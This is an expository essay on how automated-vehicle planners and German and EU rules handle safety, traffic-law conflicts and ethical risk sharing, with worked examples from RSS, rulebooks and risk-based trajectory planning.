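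Much of the third step came from the Deutscher Bundestag committee. Under the original bill, the supervisor had to approve a manoeuvre as soon as the vehicle displayed it and the data allowed an assessment. The bill did not cover what to do if the assessment was unfavourable. The committee added the duty to assess the manoeuvre and the condition about road safety. It also gave people with a claim after an accident the right to ask the vehicle's keeper for the stored data, which can show whether someone had approved a manoeuvre at the time.

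Under the ordinance, a supervisor needs a degree or a state technician's qualification in a field such as mechanical or electrical engineering, training from the manufacturer, and a driving licence for the class of vehicle. The Federal Ministry for Digital and Transport's *German Framework for Autonomous Driving* (2024) lists "no driver" and "no remote driving" among the principles of the law. The supervisor's role exists partly because the government took the Vienna Convention on Road Traffic, a 1968 treaty, to require that a person be able to deactivate the system.

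When the fixed rules in this procedure run out, a human supervisor has to decide whether the manoeuvre is safe. The approval clause does not mention legality.

The procedure does not help the car behind the cyclist. That car can continue lawfully by following the cyclist for several kilometres, so it does not meet the condition that it could continue "only" by breaking the law, and nobody is asked whether it may cross the double line. The procedure also does not help a vehicle that cannot follow the traffic rules at a particular place. The official reasons for the bill propose removing such places from the approved operating area, and they mention railway crossings without barriers and stretches next to field and forest tracks.

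The ordinance takes into account that stopping can itself cause harm. Normally the supervisor must investigate why the vehicle stopped, and whether it had to, before letting it leave the minimal-risk condition. But if the stopped vehicle endangers or obstructs traffic, someone must remove it from the road at once, and the supervisor investigates afterwards. *Rechtsrahmen für autonomes Fahren zukunftsfest gestalten* (2026), a position paper from the German digital industry association Bitkom, calls for a workable reading of this duty, in line with the rules for conventional vehicles.

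### The matching rules in the European Union

The consolidated version of EU Regulation 2022/1426, dated 24 March 2026, includes one amendment, the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026), which deals mainly with automated valet parking. It leaves the general performance requirements of 2022 as they were, and these resemble the German rules closely:

| Situation | German Act and ordinance | EU regulation |
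|---|---|---|
| Human life and other interests conflict | Human life has the highest priority | Human life has the highest priority |
| Every option endangers someone's life | No weighting by personal characteristics | No weighting by personal characteristics |
| Occupants or people outside | People outside may not rank lower | People outside may not rank lower |
| The only way forward breaks traffic law | Stop and propose a manoeuvre | No specific clause, only a general duty to obey traffic rules |
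| A person approves a manoeuvre | Technical supervision, if road safety allows | An operator, while the vehicle is at a standstill |

The main difference is in the fourth row. The European Commission requires a minimal-risk manoeuvre when the vehicle reaches the edge of its operational design domain or can no longer drive because of a failure, but does not list a blocked road as a trigger. A shuttle behind the van could wait in traffic until an operator confirmed a way round. But if it had gone into a minimal-risk condition because of the van, it could leave that condition only after a self-check or an operator confirmed that the cause had gone. Read literally, this rule would keep the shuttle there until somebody towed the van away.

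The EU text also requires the avoidance strategy to account for road users' vulnerability. This requirement is consistent with the ban on weighing personal characteristics if vulnerability means being on foot or on a bicycle. It is harder to apply to an elderly pedestrian whose bones break easily, because that vulnerability is a personal characteristic, and the regulation does not resolve this conflict.

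The 2026 amendment requires valet parking systems to avoid all collisions with road users or obstacles that are in their path or move into it, whereas other driverless systems must avoid only reasonably foreseeable collisions. The stricter rule would be impossible to meet on a motorway, but it is feasible for valet parking because the vehicle may not exceed 30 km/h, and hard braking from that speed stops a car in about four and a half metres. If someone could step out closer than that, the manufacturer must make the car drive more slowly.

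### Responsibility-Sensitive Safety

The German ordinance requires an "appropriate" distance from the vehicle ahead, and the EU regulation uses the same word. Neither gives a number. Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), the model that Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues proposed in 2017, is an attempt to supply one. It starts from the duty of care in accident law, under which people must take reasonable care when they do something that could hurt others. Courts usually work out what was reasonable after an accident. RSS offers definitions that software can apply beforehand, built on five rules:

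- Do not hit another vehicle from behind.
- Do not cut in recklessly.
- Do not take the right of way unless others give it.
- Be careful where visibility is limited.
- If it is possible to avoid an accident without causing another, do so.

A car that follows these rules should never cause an accident, but it may still be in one. In the middle lane of a motorway, with traffic on all sides, it cannot stop other vehicles from driving into it. Like the German ordinance, the fifth rule leaves the motorway case open. It does not require the car to swerve into the motorcyclist, since that would cause another accident, and it does not compare the two injuries.

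The mathematics is easiest to see in the first rule. For two cars driving in the same direction, the smallest safe gap is

*d* = *vρ* + ½*aρ*² + (*v* + *aρ*)² / (2*b*) − *u*² / (2*B*)

or zero if the formula gives a negative number. The symbols, with values for an example at 72 km/h, are:

| Symbol | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| *d* | Smallest safe gap, from the front of the following car to the rear of the leading car | To be calculated |
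| *v* | Speed of the following car | 20 m/s |
| *u* | Speed of the leading car | 20 m/s |
| *ρ* | Response time of the following car | 0.5 s |
| *a* | Greatest acceleration of the following car during the response time | 3 m/s² |
| *b* | Minimum braking of the following car after the response time | 4 m/s² |
| *B* | Maximum braking of the leading car | 8 m/s² |

The formula describes a bad case, in which the leading car brakes as hard as it can while the following car is still accelerating. During the half-second response, the following car covers 10 metres at its original speed and another 0.4 metres because it is accelerating. By then it is travelling at 21.5 m/s and needs 57.8 metres to stop. The leading car stops in 25 metres. The gap must therefore be 10 + 0.4 + 57.8 − 25, or about 43 metres. At its original speed, the following car would cover that distance in just over two seconds,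 which is close to the two-second rule many learner drivers are taught.

To show that this gap is enough, Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues compare where the two cars stop. The following car brakes more gently than the leading one, so once their speeds are equal, the gap can only shrink until both are stationary. If there is still a gap when both have stopped, the cars didn't collide earlier. They extend the proof to a whole journey by induction. Whenever the gap becomes unsafe, the following car has the response time to react and must then brake at *b* or harder until the gap is safe again or it has stopped. No collision can happen in that interval, and the same reasoning applies to the next one. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) reports a proof of this part of RSS in KeYmaera X, a program that checks proofs about moving systems, and carries the result over to code for testing in simulation.

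The proof holds only if its assumptions are true. Suppose the leading car has unusually good brakes and brakes at 10 m/s² when the formula allowed for 8. It then stops in only 20 metres, and a following car that did no more than the rule required would hit it at about 23 km/h. Assuming a higher *B* makes such a collision less likely but lengthens the required gap. If *B* were infinite, the car would have to treat every vehicle ahead as stationary, and at 72 km/h it would need a gap of 68 metres.

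### Turning traffic law into logic

Traffic law regulates more than distance, and engineers can make a planner obey its other rules by translating them into formal logic. They first break a rule into statements that the software can evaluate as true or false, such as "this line is solid" and "the car overlaps this line". They then connect these statements with operators for time, such as "always" and "until". The ban on crossing a solid line becomes the constraint "always, if the line is solid, the car does not overlap it". If the planner predicts a trajectory for five seconds in steps of a tenth of a second, it checks the constraint at 50 points and rejects the trajectory if any check fails.

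Another kind of logic, deontic logic, has operators for obligation and permission. *Algorithmic Ethics* (2021) applies it to RSS, which in this reading obliges a car to avoid aggressive driving but permits it to drive assertively. The logic applies to the planner's high-level choices and doesn't depend on the equations of motion, so engineers can work out what a set of duties implies before they decide how the car will steer and brake. The paper doesn't cover general traffic law, which would be a much bigger job.

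Many legal terms are vague. The German traffic code, the Bundesministerium der Justiz's *Straßenverkehrs-Ordnung (StVO)* (2013), opens by requiring "constant caution" of everyone on the road. A human driver has some idea of what this means near a school at lunchtime, but someone has to turn it into a speed, a distance or a probability for a planner, and the code gives none of these.

Exceptions are harder to deal with, because nobody can be sure of having listed them all. Even the simplest RSS rule, that the rear car is responsible for a collision from behind, needed some. A car can roll backwards down a hill into the car behind it, or reverse suddenly into a parking space, and most people would then blame the car in front. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues therefore had to write a separate definition for cars moving towards each other. A rule about solid lines would need exceptions for a police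 officer's directions, for roadworks and perhaps for a blocked lane, and the perception software would have to recognise each of these. According to the official reasons for the German Act, some traffic rules require communication with other people or cannot be carried out by a machine at all.

Duties can also conflict. The EU regulation requires a vehicle to obey traffic rules and also to adapt to the surrounding traffic, for example by avoiding disruption to its flow. Behind the broken-down van, no trajectory does both if crossing the line is illegal. A planner that treats both duties as constraints rejects every trajectory and has no way to choose among them. Section 1e requires the vehicle to stop in this case. Another option is to let the planner break the less important rule.

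RSS avoids some conflicts through its choice of duties. In the single-lane case, each car ahead sets an upper limit on how much the following car may accelerate, and by obeying the lowest limit the car obeys them all. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues point out that this would fail if a car also had to speed up when someone approached fast from behind, because it might have to brake for the car in front at the same time. They left that duty out, which helps keep the rules consistent but requires less of the car being approached than a considerate driver might do.

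### Replacing a vague word with a number

A defender of fixed rules can reply that legislators know how to make vague rules precise. They turned "not too fast" into speed limits, and they could do the same with "appropriate" and "cautious". Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues likewise want regulators to set the parameters of their model, because these determine what every driver may assume about the others. They accept different values for robotic cars or for wet and icy roads.

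The German ordinance defines an appropriate following distance by referring to section 4 of the traffic code, which generally requires a gap large enough for a driver to stop behind the vehicle ahead even if it brakes suddenly. This definition is still vague because the code does not state how hard a sudden stop is. In the example above, RSS gives a distance of 43 metres instead. A police officer could measure that gap, a court could check it, and two manufacturers with the same parameters would have to keep the same distance.

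But the required gap depends heavily on the parameters. If regulators let an automated car count on braking at 6 m/s² instead of 4, the gap falls from 43 metres to 24. A lane of five-metre cars travelling at 72 km/h could then carry about 2,500 of them an hour instead of 1,500. If regulators instead halve both braking values for a wet road, the gap grows from 43 metres to 76. Engineers can measure how well a car brakes, but that doesn't settle how many extra collisions a society should accept in return for shorter queues. It helps that the threshold makes this choice public, but regulators still have to make it, and a poor value would apply to every car at once.

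The threshold also needs a rule for when other drivers break it. On a busy road, drivers will move into a gap of 43 metres. Suppose one cuts in 20 metres ahead at the same speed, leaving the automated car too close. Under RSS, the automated car must brake after its response time. At 4 m/s², it would take about a second and lose 14 km/h before the gap was safe again. If this happened every minute, the car would annoy the drivers behind it and might put them at risk. Regulators could allow a gentler recovery after a cut-in, but they would then have to define a cut-in and decide how long the car may stay too close.

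The reply mostly succeeds for following distance. Physics provides the form of the rule, and regulators have to agree on a few values and at least one exception. The reply seems less likely to work for the solid line behind the broken-down van, because it is hard to decide what counts as a good enough reason to cross. A legislature could let a shuttle cross after waiting for 60 seconds, but without a further rule to distinguish a broken-down van from a queue at a red light, the shuttle would cross the line to pass either one.

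## Ranking the rules so that lesser ones give way

For the shuttle behind the broken-down van, the ban on crossing the solid line conflicts with the duty to keep traffic moving. Programmers could write an exception for each conflict, but Halder, Kiltz and colleagues (2026), in *Lexicographic Minimum-Violation Motion Planning using Signal Temporal Logic*, consider listing all the combinations cumbersome and often intractable. Instead, the designer can rank the rules by importance in advance. When the vehicle cannot obey them all, it breaks the least important one, by the smallest amount it can.

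A ranking of rules is much shorter than a list of exceptions. Ranking 15 rules settles all 105 possible conflicts between two of them, including conflicts nobody thought of. It also lets the vehicle choose when every option is bad. *Risk-Aware Rulebooks for Multi-Objective Trajectory Evaluation under Uncertainty* (Wongpiromsarn, 2026) gives the example of a highway with a 65 mph limit where most people drive at 80. Obeying the limit and keeping up with traffic may each raise the risk of an accident.

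### Duties as constraints, preferences as costs

An early version of this idea came from control engineering at Stanford University. Gerdes and Thornton (2016), in *Implementable Ethics for Autonomous Vehicles*, use model predictive control, which repeats four steps:

1. A model of the car predicts where a sequence of steering and braking commands would take it over the next few seconds.
2. An optimiser looks for the sequence that meets every constraint at the lowest cost.
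3. The car carries out only the first command in the sequence.
4. The sensors take new measurements, and the process starts again.

*Real-Time Rulebook-Aware Nonlinear MPC for Autonomous Driving with Priority-Biased Tiered Slacks* (Hajieghrary, Walter and colleagues, 2026) describes a planner from the truck company Torc Robotics that covers the next three seconds in 30 steps and replans ten times a second.

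Gerdes and Thornton's simplest cost function has two terms:

*J* = *C*₁ × (sum of squared distances from the intended path) + *C*₂ × (sum of changes in steering angle)

Raising the weight *C*₂ makes the ride smoother but lets the car stray further from the path. A weight like this expresses a consequentialist trade-off, whereas a constraint expresses a duty, because no improvement elsewhere can justify breaking it. A designer who thinks the car should avoid a pedestrian however sharply it has to steer should therefore write a constraint. Weighting the collision a million times more heavily than the steering would still treat the duty as a trade-off, and Gerdes and Thornton add that such a large difference in weights can make the calculation unstable and the steering erratic.

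The car must still act when no sequence of commands satisfies all the constraints, so the engineers soften them. Each constraint can be exceeded by an amount called slack, which carries a very large penalty per unit, and the penalty is larger for more important duties. The car therefore treats its duties as absolute unless they conflict, and then weighs the breaches against each other.

Gerdes and Thornton propose that a car give first priority to avoiding collisions with pedestrians and cyclists, then with other vehicles, then with other objects. They rank collisions rather than injuries because a car can use its sensors to sort objects into these classes but cannot reliably predict who will be hurt and how badly. They accept that the car may sometimes cause heavy property damage to spare a pedestrian a minor injury, in return for rules that people can understand.

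Gerdes and Thornton treat traffic law differently, and suggest programming it as a cost. They conclude that drivers weigh the law against other aims, since people roll through stop signs and cross double yellow lines to pass double-parked cars. In their simulations, a car with hard constraints on both lane boundaries stops behind an obstacle and adds to the blockage. With softer boundaries it goes around, while the constraint against collisions keeps it out of the way of oncoming traffic. Thornton's 2018 thesis, *Autonomous vehicle motion planning with ethical considerations*, reports experiments with an automated vehicle on an obstructed road with a double yellow line. Gerdes and Thornton are right about human drivers, but that is a weak reason to program a whole fleet to do the same. They themselves find the thought of a car that systematically bends the law "somewhat unsettling".

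### Rulebooks

In *Liability, Ethics, and Culture-Aware Behavior Specification using Rulebooks*, Censi, Slutsky and colleagues (2019) put traffic law, ethics and comfort into a single order. They worked at nuTonomy, a self-driving car company whose production code had about 15 rules. They estimated that covering all the traffic rules of Massachusetts or Singapore would take about 200, including rules as minor as "do not scare farm animals".

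Each rule in a rulebook is a formula that measures how badly a trajectory breaks it, with zero meaning full compliance. The choice of measure matters because the designers expect the car to break rules sometimes. If a speed rule measures how long the car exceeds 45 km/h, rather than only whether it does, a car that has to exceed the limit will keep that time short. For collisions with people, Censi and colleagues suggest measuring the kinetic energy transferred to human bodies, so that a car that cannot avoid the collision at least slows down.

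The second part of a rulebook is the order. Two rules can stand in one of three relations:

- One ranks above the other, as avoiding collisions ranks above using the indicators correctly.
- They have equal rank, in which case the designer may merge them into one rule with a weighted sum.
- The designer has not ranked them against each other. Wongpiromsarn's example is the safety of property and the safety of animals.

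Trajectory *x* is at least as good as trajectory *y* if, for every rule that *x* breaks more than *y* does, there is a higher-ranked rule that *x* breaks less. If the designer has ranked all the rules in a single line, you compare the trajectories from the top rule down, and the better one is the one that breaks the first rule on which they differ less. This is called a lexicographic order, because dictionaries sort words the same way. *Risk-Aware Optimal Control with Rulebooks* (2026) treats this strict ranking as the special case of a rulebook in which every rule has its own level, and the ordinary weighted sum as the special case in which all the rules share one level.

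### The stopped van, worked through

Suppose a van has broken down close to the solid line. The shuttle behind it can wait for the tow truck, cross the line into an empty lane, or squeeze between the van and the kerb, where a pedestrian is standing. The designer has ranked three rules, with the most important first: stay at least a metre from pedestrians, don't cross a solid line, and don't cause delay. All the numbers are illustrative. Each weighted sum adds 10 points for each centimetre of missing clearance, 1 point for each second of delay, and either 20 or 60 points for each second over the line.

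| Trajectory | Missing clearance | Time over the line | Delay | Sum at 20 points | Sum at 60 points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wait | 0 cm | 0 s | 300 s | 300 | 300 |
| Cross the line | 0 cm | 4 s | 5 s | 85 | 245 |
| Squeeze past | 20 cm | 0 s | 10 s | 210 | 210 |

Under the strict ranking, the clearance rule eliminates squeezing past and the line rule eliminates crossing. The shuttle therefore waits, and would do so even if the tow truck took three hours, because both alternatives are eliminated before delay is considered.

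With 20 points for each second over the line, the weighted sum makes the shuttle cross and ranks waiting last. This seems the more sensible result. But if a regulator asks for stricter compliance with traffic law and the manufacturer triples the weight on crossing the line, the shuttle squeezes past the pedestrian instead. Under the strict ranking, no change to the lower rules could have this effect, because clearance comes first.

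The designer could get the shuttle moving by ranking the rule against delay above the rule against crossing the line, but then the shuttle would cross to save a single second. Censi and colleagues use a narrower rule, which a trajectory breaks only if an obstacle blocks it. Ranking this rule between the clearance rule and the line rule eliminates waiting and leaves crossing as the best option. Someone still has to define what counts as an obstacle. In a similar example from Halder and colleagues, the car also has to return to its lane eventually, so a trajectory that goes back ranks above the one that makes the most progress.

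If the blockage rule ranks above both the clearance and lane-keeping rules, but the designer has not ranked those two against each other, waiting is still eliminated. Crossing the line is worse for lane keeping and squeezing past is worse for clearance, with no higher rule to make up for either. The rulebook therefore ranks neither option above the other. Censi and colleagues intend this, since it leaves manufacturers free to make the choice. That choice can matter a great deal. When they ran their planner on a stationary vehicle in the lane, it crossed the lane boundary if clearance ranked first, but stayed in the lane and passed too close if lane keeping ranked first.

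### Why large weights do not make a ranking

According to Halder and colleagues, no set of weights reproduces a strict ranking of rules in general, even if each rule's weight is far larger than that of the rule below it. If a centimetre of missing clearance adds a million penalty points and a second of delay adds one, the car will still give up a millionth of a centimetre of clearance to save more than a second. That trade is harmless, but the car may give up more clearance when the weights are closer together, as they have to be for the calculation to stay stable.

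The usual way to apply a strict ranking is to solve one optimization problem per rule, starting with the most important and holding each result fixed while solving the next, which takes longer with each added rule. Halder and colleagues instead round each violation to one of a limited number of levels and join the levels into one binary number, with the most important rule's digits first. Choosing the option with the smallest number then follows the ranking, except where rounding removes small differences between violations.

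Hajieghrary and colleagues chose weights, partly because solving several problems in every cycle would have been too slow. They sort their constraints into four tiers (safety, traffic rules, comfort and efficiency) and give each tier a much larger penalty than the one below. They say this makes the planner more likely to break lesser rules than higher ones, but doesn't guarantee it. Because the penalty grows with the square of the violation, very small breaches of even the top tier add almost no penalty.

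They tested the planner in simulation on 150 traffic scenes recorded by the robotaxi company Waymo. With a limit on computing time, it took a median of 28 milliseconds per plan and a maximum of 104. It relaxed its collision-distance constraint in 2.5% of steps and its route constraint in about 17%. On 16 safety and traffic rules, it did about as well on average as the recorded human drivers, but it kept to the speed limit and the drivable surface about two percentage points less often. These results are encouraging for a prototype, but the simulator gave the planner perfect knowledge of its surroundings, and the planner had no separate term for 12 of the 25 rules used for scoring, including stopping at stop signs.

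The distinction between constraints and weights is also less clear in planners that learn. In *Learning to Drive Ethically*, Li and Okhrin (2025) train a planner by trial and error to drive well while keeping the expected risk to road users below a limit. The training algorithm enforces this limit through a weight, which it adjusts according to how far the risk exceeds the limit. Unlike a constraint on each trajectory, the limit applies to the expected total risk over time, so it doesn't rule out any particular risky manoeuvre.

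### Small gains at the top, large losses below

Under a strict ranking, a vehicle must accept any loss on a lower rule to avoid the slightest breach of a higher one. *Machine Ethics and Automated Vehicles* (Goodall, 2020) illustrates the danger with the science-fiction writer Isaac Asimov's first law of robotics, which forbids harming a human. A car that followed this law literally might not brake before a crash, because braking would first give its occupants whiplash.

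Wongpiromsarn works through a more realistic case. A car travelling at 15 m/s is 25 metres from a group of people on the pavement. Avoiding pedestrians ranks above lane keeping, which ranks above both traffic flow and comfort. The probabilities are again illustrative:

| Action | Chance of hitting a pedestrian | Other rules broken |
|---|---|---|
| Keep going | 0.1% | None |
| Slow down gently | 1% | Traffic flow |
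| Brake to a stop | 0 | Traffic flow and comfort |
| Keep going but move over by 1 m | 0 | Lane keeping |

Slowing gently carries the highest chance of a collision because some pedestrians take it as an invitation to cross. Under a strict ranking, the car would brake to a stop for every such group it met, since any reduction in risk outweighs any amount of delay.

The usual remedy is to set a threshold for each rule and have the planner ignore any risk below it. Wongpiromsarn defines the violation as the larger of zero and the risk minus the threshold. The car keeps going if the designer tolerates a 0.1% chance of a collision, but moves over if the designer tolerates less than that and allows a metre's deviation from the lane. Wongpiromsarn concludes that no trajectory is best under every choice of threshold and risk measure.

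A planner that ignores small differences in risk can produce a circular ranking. Suppose it chooses the trajectory with less pedestrian risk, but chooses the one with less delay when the risks differ by less than 10 units. Trajectory A has a risk of 0 and a delay of 20 seconds, B has 6 and 10 seconds, and C has 12 and no delay. B beats A, and C beats B, but A beats C, so there is no best trajectory. Wongpiromsarn avoids this by counting only the risk above a fixed threshold. With a threshold of 10, the violations for A, B and C are 0, 0 and 2, so A and B tie on risk and B wins because it has less delay.

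Thresholds therefore deal with the objection about trivial gains, but they can also make a car accept risks it could easily avoid. A car that tolerates a 0.1% risk of hitting somebody but no deviation from its lane drives straight on, even if moving over by a metre would remove the risk. At that rate it would hit somebody about once in every thousand groups, so a real threshold would have to be far lower. Choosing the threshold means deciding how much safety to give up for smoother traffic, a trade-off that the ranking seemed to make unnecessary.

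### Who sets the order

Censi and colleagues found that every priority between groups of rules was open to discussion, except that human safety comes first. They wrote that national and global regulation should set the rules and priorities on safety and liability after an informed public debate, and that "it should not be up to engineers" to choose them. Manufacturers would then fill in the rest, and Censi and colleagues prove that a manufacturer can rank rules that the regulator left unranked, or add new ones at the bottom, without reversing any preference the regulator has fixed. Section 1e of the German Road Traffic Act, which puts human life at the top, could be the start of such an order.

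One of their own experiments shows why the choice should be public. Two vehicles appear about 12 metres ahead of a car travelling at 9.5 m/s, one in each lane, and both move slowly towards it. Because the researchers limited its braking to 3.5 m/s², the car needs almost 13 metres to stop. If all collisions count equally, the car swerves into the opposite lane, where it has more room to brake and hits the other vehicle at a lower speed. If collisions that would be the car's fault rank higher, it stays in its lane and hits the vehicle that is driving on the wrong side. The second ranking reduces the company's liability but makes the crash harder.

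Engineers who rank the rules themselves may draw on convictions that others don't share. Németh (2023), in *Coordinated Control Design for Ethical Maneuvering of Autonomous Vehicles*, calls the choice of an ethical concept a human decision and bases a controller on principles of Protestant ethics. Even a legislature might need more than one ranking. *ScenicRules* (2026), a set of test scenarios for automated driving, notes that an ambulance on duty may put progress above the rules of the road and drive against traffic. Each additional ranking needs a rule about when it applies, which brings back some of the exceptions that ranking was meant to replace.

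### Rankings compared with people's judgements

If the public is to have a say, it helps to know whether a ranking picks the trajectories people prefer. In *The Reasonable Crowd*, Helou, Dusi and colleagues (2021) showed experienced North American drivers pairs of simulated videos of a car handling the same scene in two ways, and asked which was more reasonable. Sixty-five people judged 1,682 pairs and gave more than 40,000 answers. Experts had ranked 14 rules without seeing the data.

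The experts' rulebook could not compare the videos in 118 of the pairs, mostly because it did not rank the gap on the car's left against the gap on its right. On the rest, it matched the crowd's overall verdict 78.9% of the time. The median participant did somewhat better, at 84.1%, though that figure is not limited to the pairs the rulebook could compare. Some of the rulebook's errors were probably unavoidable, because the crowd split 60 to 40 or closer on 180 pairs. On 763 pairs, more than 90% chose the same video.

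The test scenes were also fairly easy. All were sunny, with no traffic lights, stop signs or bicycles, and the other road users did not react to the car. The videos didn't always show clearly whether a collision had happened, which made judgements about the most important rules less reliable.

*DriveJudge* (2026), a more recent project that uses AI models to evaluate driving, started from another set of human preferences and removed the pairs in which neither trajectory was clearly better. This gives a cleaner benchmark, but we can learn little from a planner's score on it about how the planner handles close calls. In the project's examples of removed trajectories, the researchers label it reasonable for a car to edge across a double yellow line because a truck has stopped in front of it, and unreasonable for a car to stay in the opposite lane too long. A rulebook can capture the second judgement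 by measuring time over the line, but the first depends on why the car crossed, and a ranking can account for that only if somebody has already turned the reason into a rule.

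## Sharing risk fairly among road users

Many driving choices break no rule, so ranking the rules does not help with them. Suppose an automated car drives down a city street with a lorry on its left and a cyclist on its right, and has enough room to keep a lawful gap on both sides. If it moves 20 cm to the left, it becomes slightly less likely to hit the cyclist and slightly more likely to hit the lorry. The cyclist would suffer most if the car hit the cyclist, and the car's occupant would suffer most if it hit the lorry. Wherever the car drives in its lane, it divides a small risk between these two people.

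People who want vehicles to share risk fairly think that most ethical questions in driving are about how to distribute risk among road users. A vehicle hardly ever has to choose whom to hit, but it constantly affects how much risk each person bears, and over millions of trips those small differences in risk lead to injuries. They think designers should decide how to distribute risk in every manoeuvre and treat the unavoidable crash as an extreme case of the same problem.

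If nobody decides how automated vehicles should share risk, manufacturers may design them to favour their occupants. *Autonomous Driving Ethics* (Geisslinger, Poszler and colleagues, 2021) cites a 2014 Google patent on how a car could position itself in its lane to reduce its own exposure to risk. Buyers tend to prefer cars that protect them, so companies have a commercial reason to build such cars. Accident totals might not reveal the result. *Enter Technico* (Hölzer, 2025) warns that a system could reduce the number of crashes while moving danger from vehicle occupants to pedestrians and cyclists. As a precedent, the European Union banned bull bars, the metal frames on the front of some cars, because they made collisions worse for people on foot. A car's habit of driving 20 cm closer to cyclists would be harder for an inspector to spot than a bull bar, because it shows up only in data.

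### From the trolley problem to the ethics of risk

Public debate about automated cars has often started from the trolley problem, a thought experiment in which a runaway trolley will kill five people unless someone diverts it onto a track where it will kill one. Geisslinger and colleagues list three ways in which driving differs. A car has to act on probabilities of harm rather than certain deaths, and it can choose from a continuous range of paths rather than two options. The thought experiment also often leaves out how the situation arose, which may matter for deciding who should bear the danger.

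The ethics of risk is the part of moral philosophy concerned with which risks people may impose on one another when nobody knows the outcome. It includes several decision rules. Under Bayes' rule, the value of each possible result is multiplied by its probability, and the right action is the one with the best total. The maximin rule ignores probabilities and favours the action whose worst possible result is least bad. The precautionary principle calls for restraint with innovations that could be disastrous. Engineers can write the first two rules as formulas and apply them to ordinary overtaking as well as to crashes.

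The European Commission's expert group on driverless mobility took a similar approach. Its fourteen members published 20 recommendations on safety, data and responsibility in *Ethics of Connected and Automated Vehicles* (Bonnefon, Černy and colleagues, 2020). In Recommendation 5, the group notes that roads are already more dangerous for some people than for others. It says that vehicles may have to behave differently around pedestrians and cyclists to give them the same protection as everyone else, and that vehicles should adapt to these people so that these people do not have to adapt to new dangers.

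Recommendation 6 deals with dilemmas. The group thought it might be impossible to regulate exactly what a vehicle does in an unavoidable crash. It proposed accepting the vehicle's behaviour as ethical if that behaviour "emerges organically from a continuous statistical distribution of risk" aimed at safer roads and equality between categories of road users. A regulator would therefore examine how the vehicle distributes risk in general, without having to judge each possible crash. The recommendations do not specify how to calculate a fair distribution, or how much extra risk an occupant should accept to protect a cyclist.

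### How the Munich planner estimates risk

A group at the Technical University of Munich has tried to fill that gap with working software. The 2021 paper set out the idea, and Geisslinger, Poszler and Lienkamp (2022), in *An Ethical Trajectory Planning Algorithm for Autonomous Vehicles*, built and tested it. The planner works in four steps:

1. It generates many possible trajectories and calculates the risk that each would impose on every road user it has detected.
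2. It sorts the trajectories into four levels of validity, according to whether they meet requirements such as a limit on risk.
3. It calculates a cost for each trajectory at the highest level that contains any.
4. It follows the cheapest one for a single time step, then starts again.

Risk is again the probability of a collision times the harm it would cause. A neural network predicts each other road user's most likely path, with a bell-shaped spread of uncertainty around it. The planner uses these predictions to calculate how likely the car is to overlap with each road user at each moment.

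Harm runs from 0 to 1 and depends mainly on how abruptly the collision would change a person's speed:

speed change = (other party's mass ÷ combined mass) × relative speed

Suppose a 1,500 kg car travelling at 54 km/h runs into the back of a cyclist who is doing 18 km/h and weighs 90 kg with the bicycle. The relative speed is 36 km/h. By this formula, the cyclist's speed changes by about 34 km/h and the car's by about 2 km/h. The planner then converts the speed change into harm with an S-shaped curve:

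*H* = 1 / (1 + exp(*c*₀ − *c*₁ × speed change − *c*₂))

The constant *c*₂ depends on which part of the vehicle takes the impact. The researchers estimated the constants from American crash records, separately for people inside vehicles and for people without that protection. They measured the probability of an injury that doctors classify as serious or worse, so the model doesn't distinguish between a death and a serious injury that the person survives. They chose this measure because they did not think an algorithm should decide whether death is worse than lifelong disability. They also left out property damage, age and gender.

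Each person's risk changes as the car moves along a trajectory. The planner keeps only the highest value for each person, because adding the values from successive moments would count the same possible crash many times.

### How the planner combines five principles

One of the five principles sets a maximum acceptable risk. If overtaking a cyclist would exceed this limit and staying behind would not, the car stays behind, however much time it loses. A limit of zero would rule out driving, because all driving carries some risk. When no trajectory is valid, for example because every one exceeds the limit, the planner chooses by risk alone and ignores comfort and progress.

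The other four principles form a weighted sum, to which the planner normally adds costs for comfort and progress:

*J* = *t* × *T* + *e* × *E* + *m* × *M* − *t* × *F*

The small letters *t*, *e* and *m* are weights. The capitals stand for the principles:

| Symbol | Principle | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| *T* | Total risk | The sum of everyone's risks, divided by the number of road users |
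| *E* | Equality | The average difference in risk between two road users, over all pairs |
| *M* | Priority for the worst-off | The greatest harm that anyone could suffer, raised to a power of at least 1 |
| *F* | Responsibility | The part of people's risk that the planner discounts because they helped to cause it |

The 2021 paper explains why no single principle is enough. Minimising total risk can leave one person with nearly all of it. Following equality alone would mean choosing two certain deaths over a case in which one person is unharmed and the other has a 1% chance of a scratch, because the two deaths are equal harms. Giving priority to the worst-off ignores probability, so it would mean choosing to injure a whole crowd with certainty, at a harm of 0.99, over a 1% chance that one person suffers a harm of 1.

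A weighted sum avoids these absurd results if the weights are sensible. It also answers the trolley problem, which the approach was supposed to avoid. Whether one person dies or five do, the greatest harm is 1, and the differences between the six people add up to 5. The options differ only in total risk, so giving total risk any positive weight makes the car kill one person to save five. The German commission of 2017 refused to draw that conclusion. Geisslinger and colleagues rely on the commission's exception for programming that reduces the number of victims before anybody knows who they will be. That seems a good defence of a policy for a whole fleet, but it is weaker once the car has detected a particular person and is calculating that person's risk.

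### A choice between two trajectories

Suppose the car between the lorry and the cyclist has two trajectories available, with these risks in arbitrary units:

| | Trajectory A | Trajectory B |
|---|---|---|
| Occupant's risk | 1 | 3 |
| Cyclist's risk | 5 | 4 |
| Sum of risks | 6 | 7 |
| Average risk (*T*) | 3 | 3.5 |
| Difference (*E*) | 4 | 1 |
| Greatest risk | 5 | 4 |

A has the lower total risk, but B spreads risk more equally and is better for the cyclist, who faces more risk than the occupant in both cases. B raises the occupant's risk by two units to lower the cyclist's by one, and people can reasonably disagree about whether that is fair.

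The choice between A and B depends on the weights. For simplicity, let *M* be the greatest risk and leave out responsibility. If all the weights are 1, A scores 3 + 4 + 5 = 12 and B scores 3.5 + 1 + 4 = 8.5, so the car takes B, which has the lower score. If the designer raises only the weight on total risk to 8, both score 33. Above 8, the car takes A. A limit of 4.5 on anyone's risk would rule out A whatever the weights.

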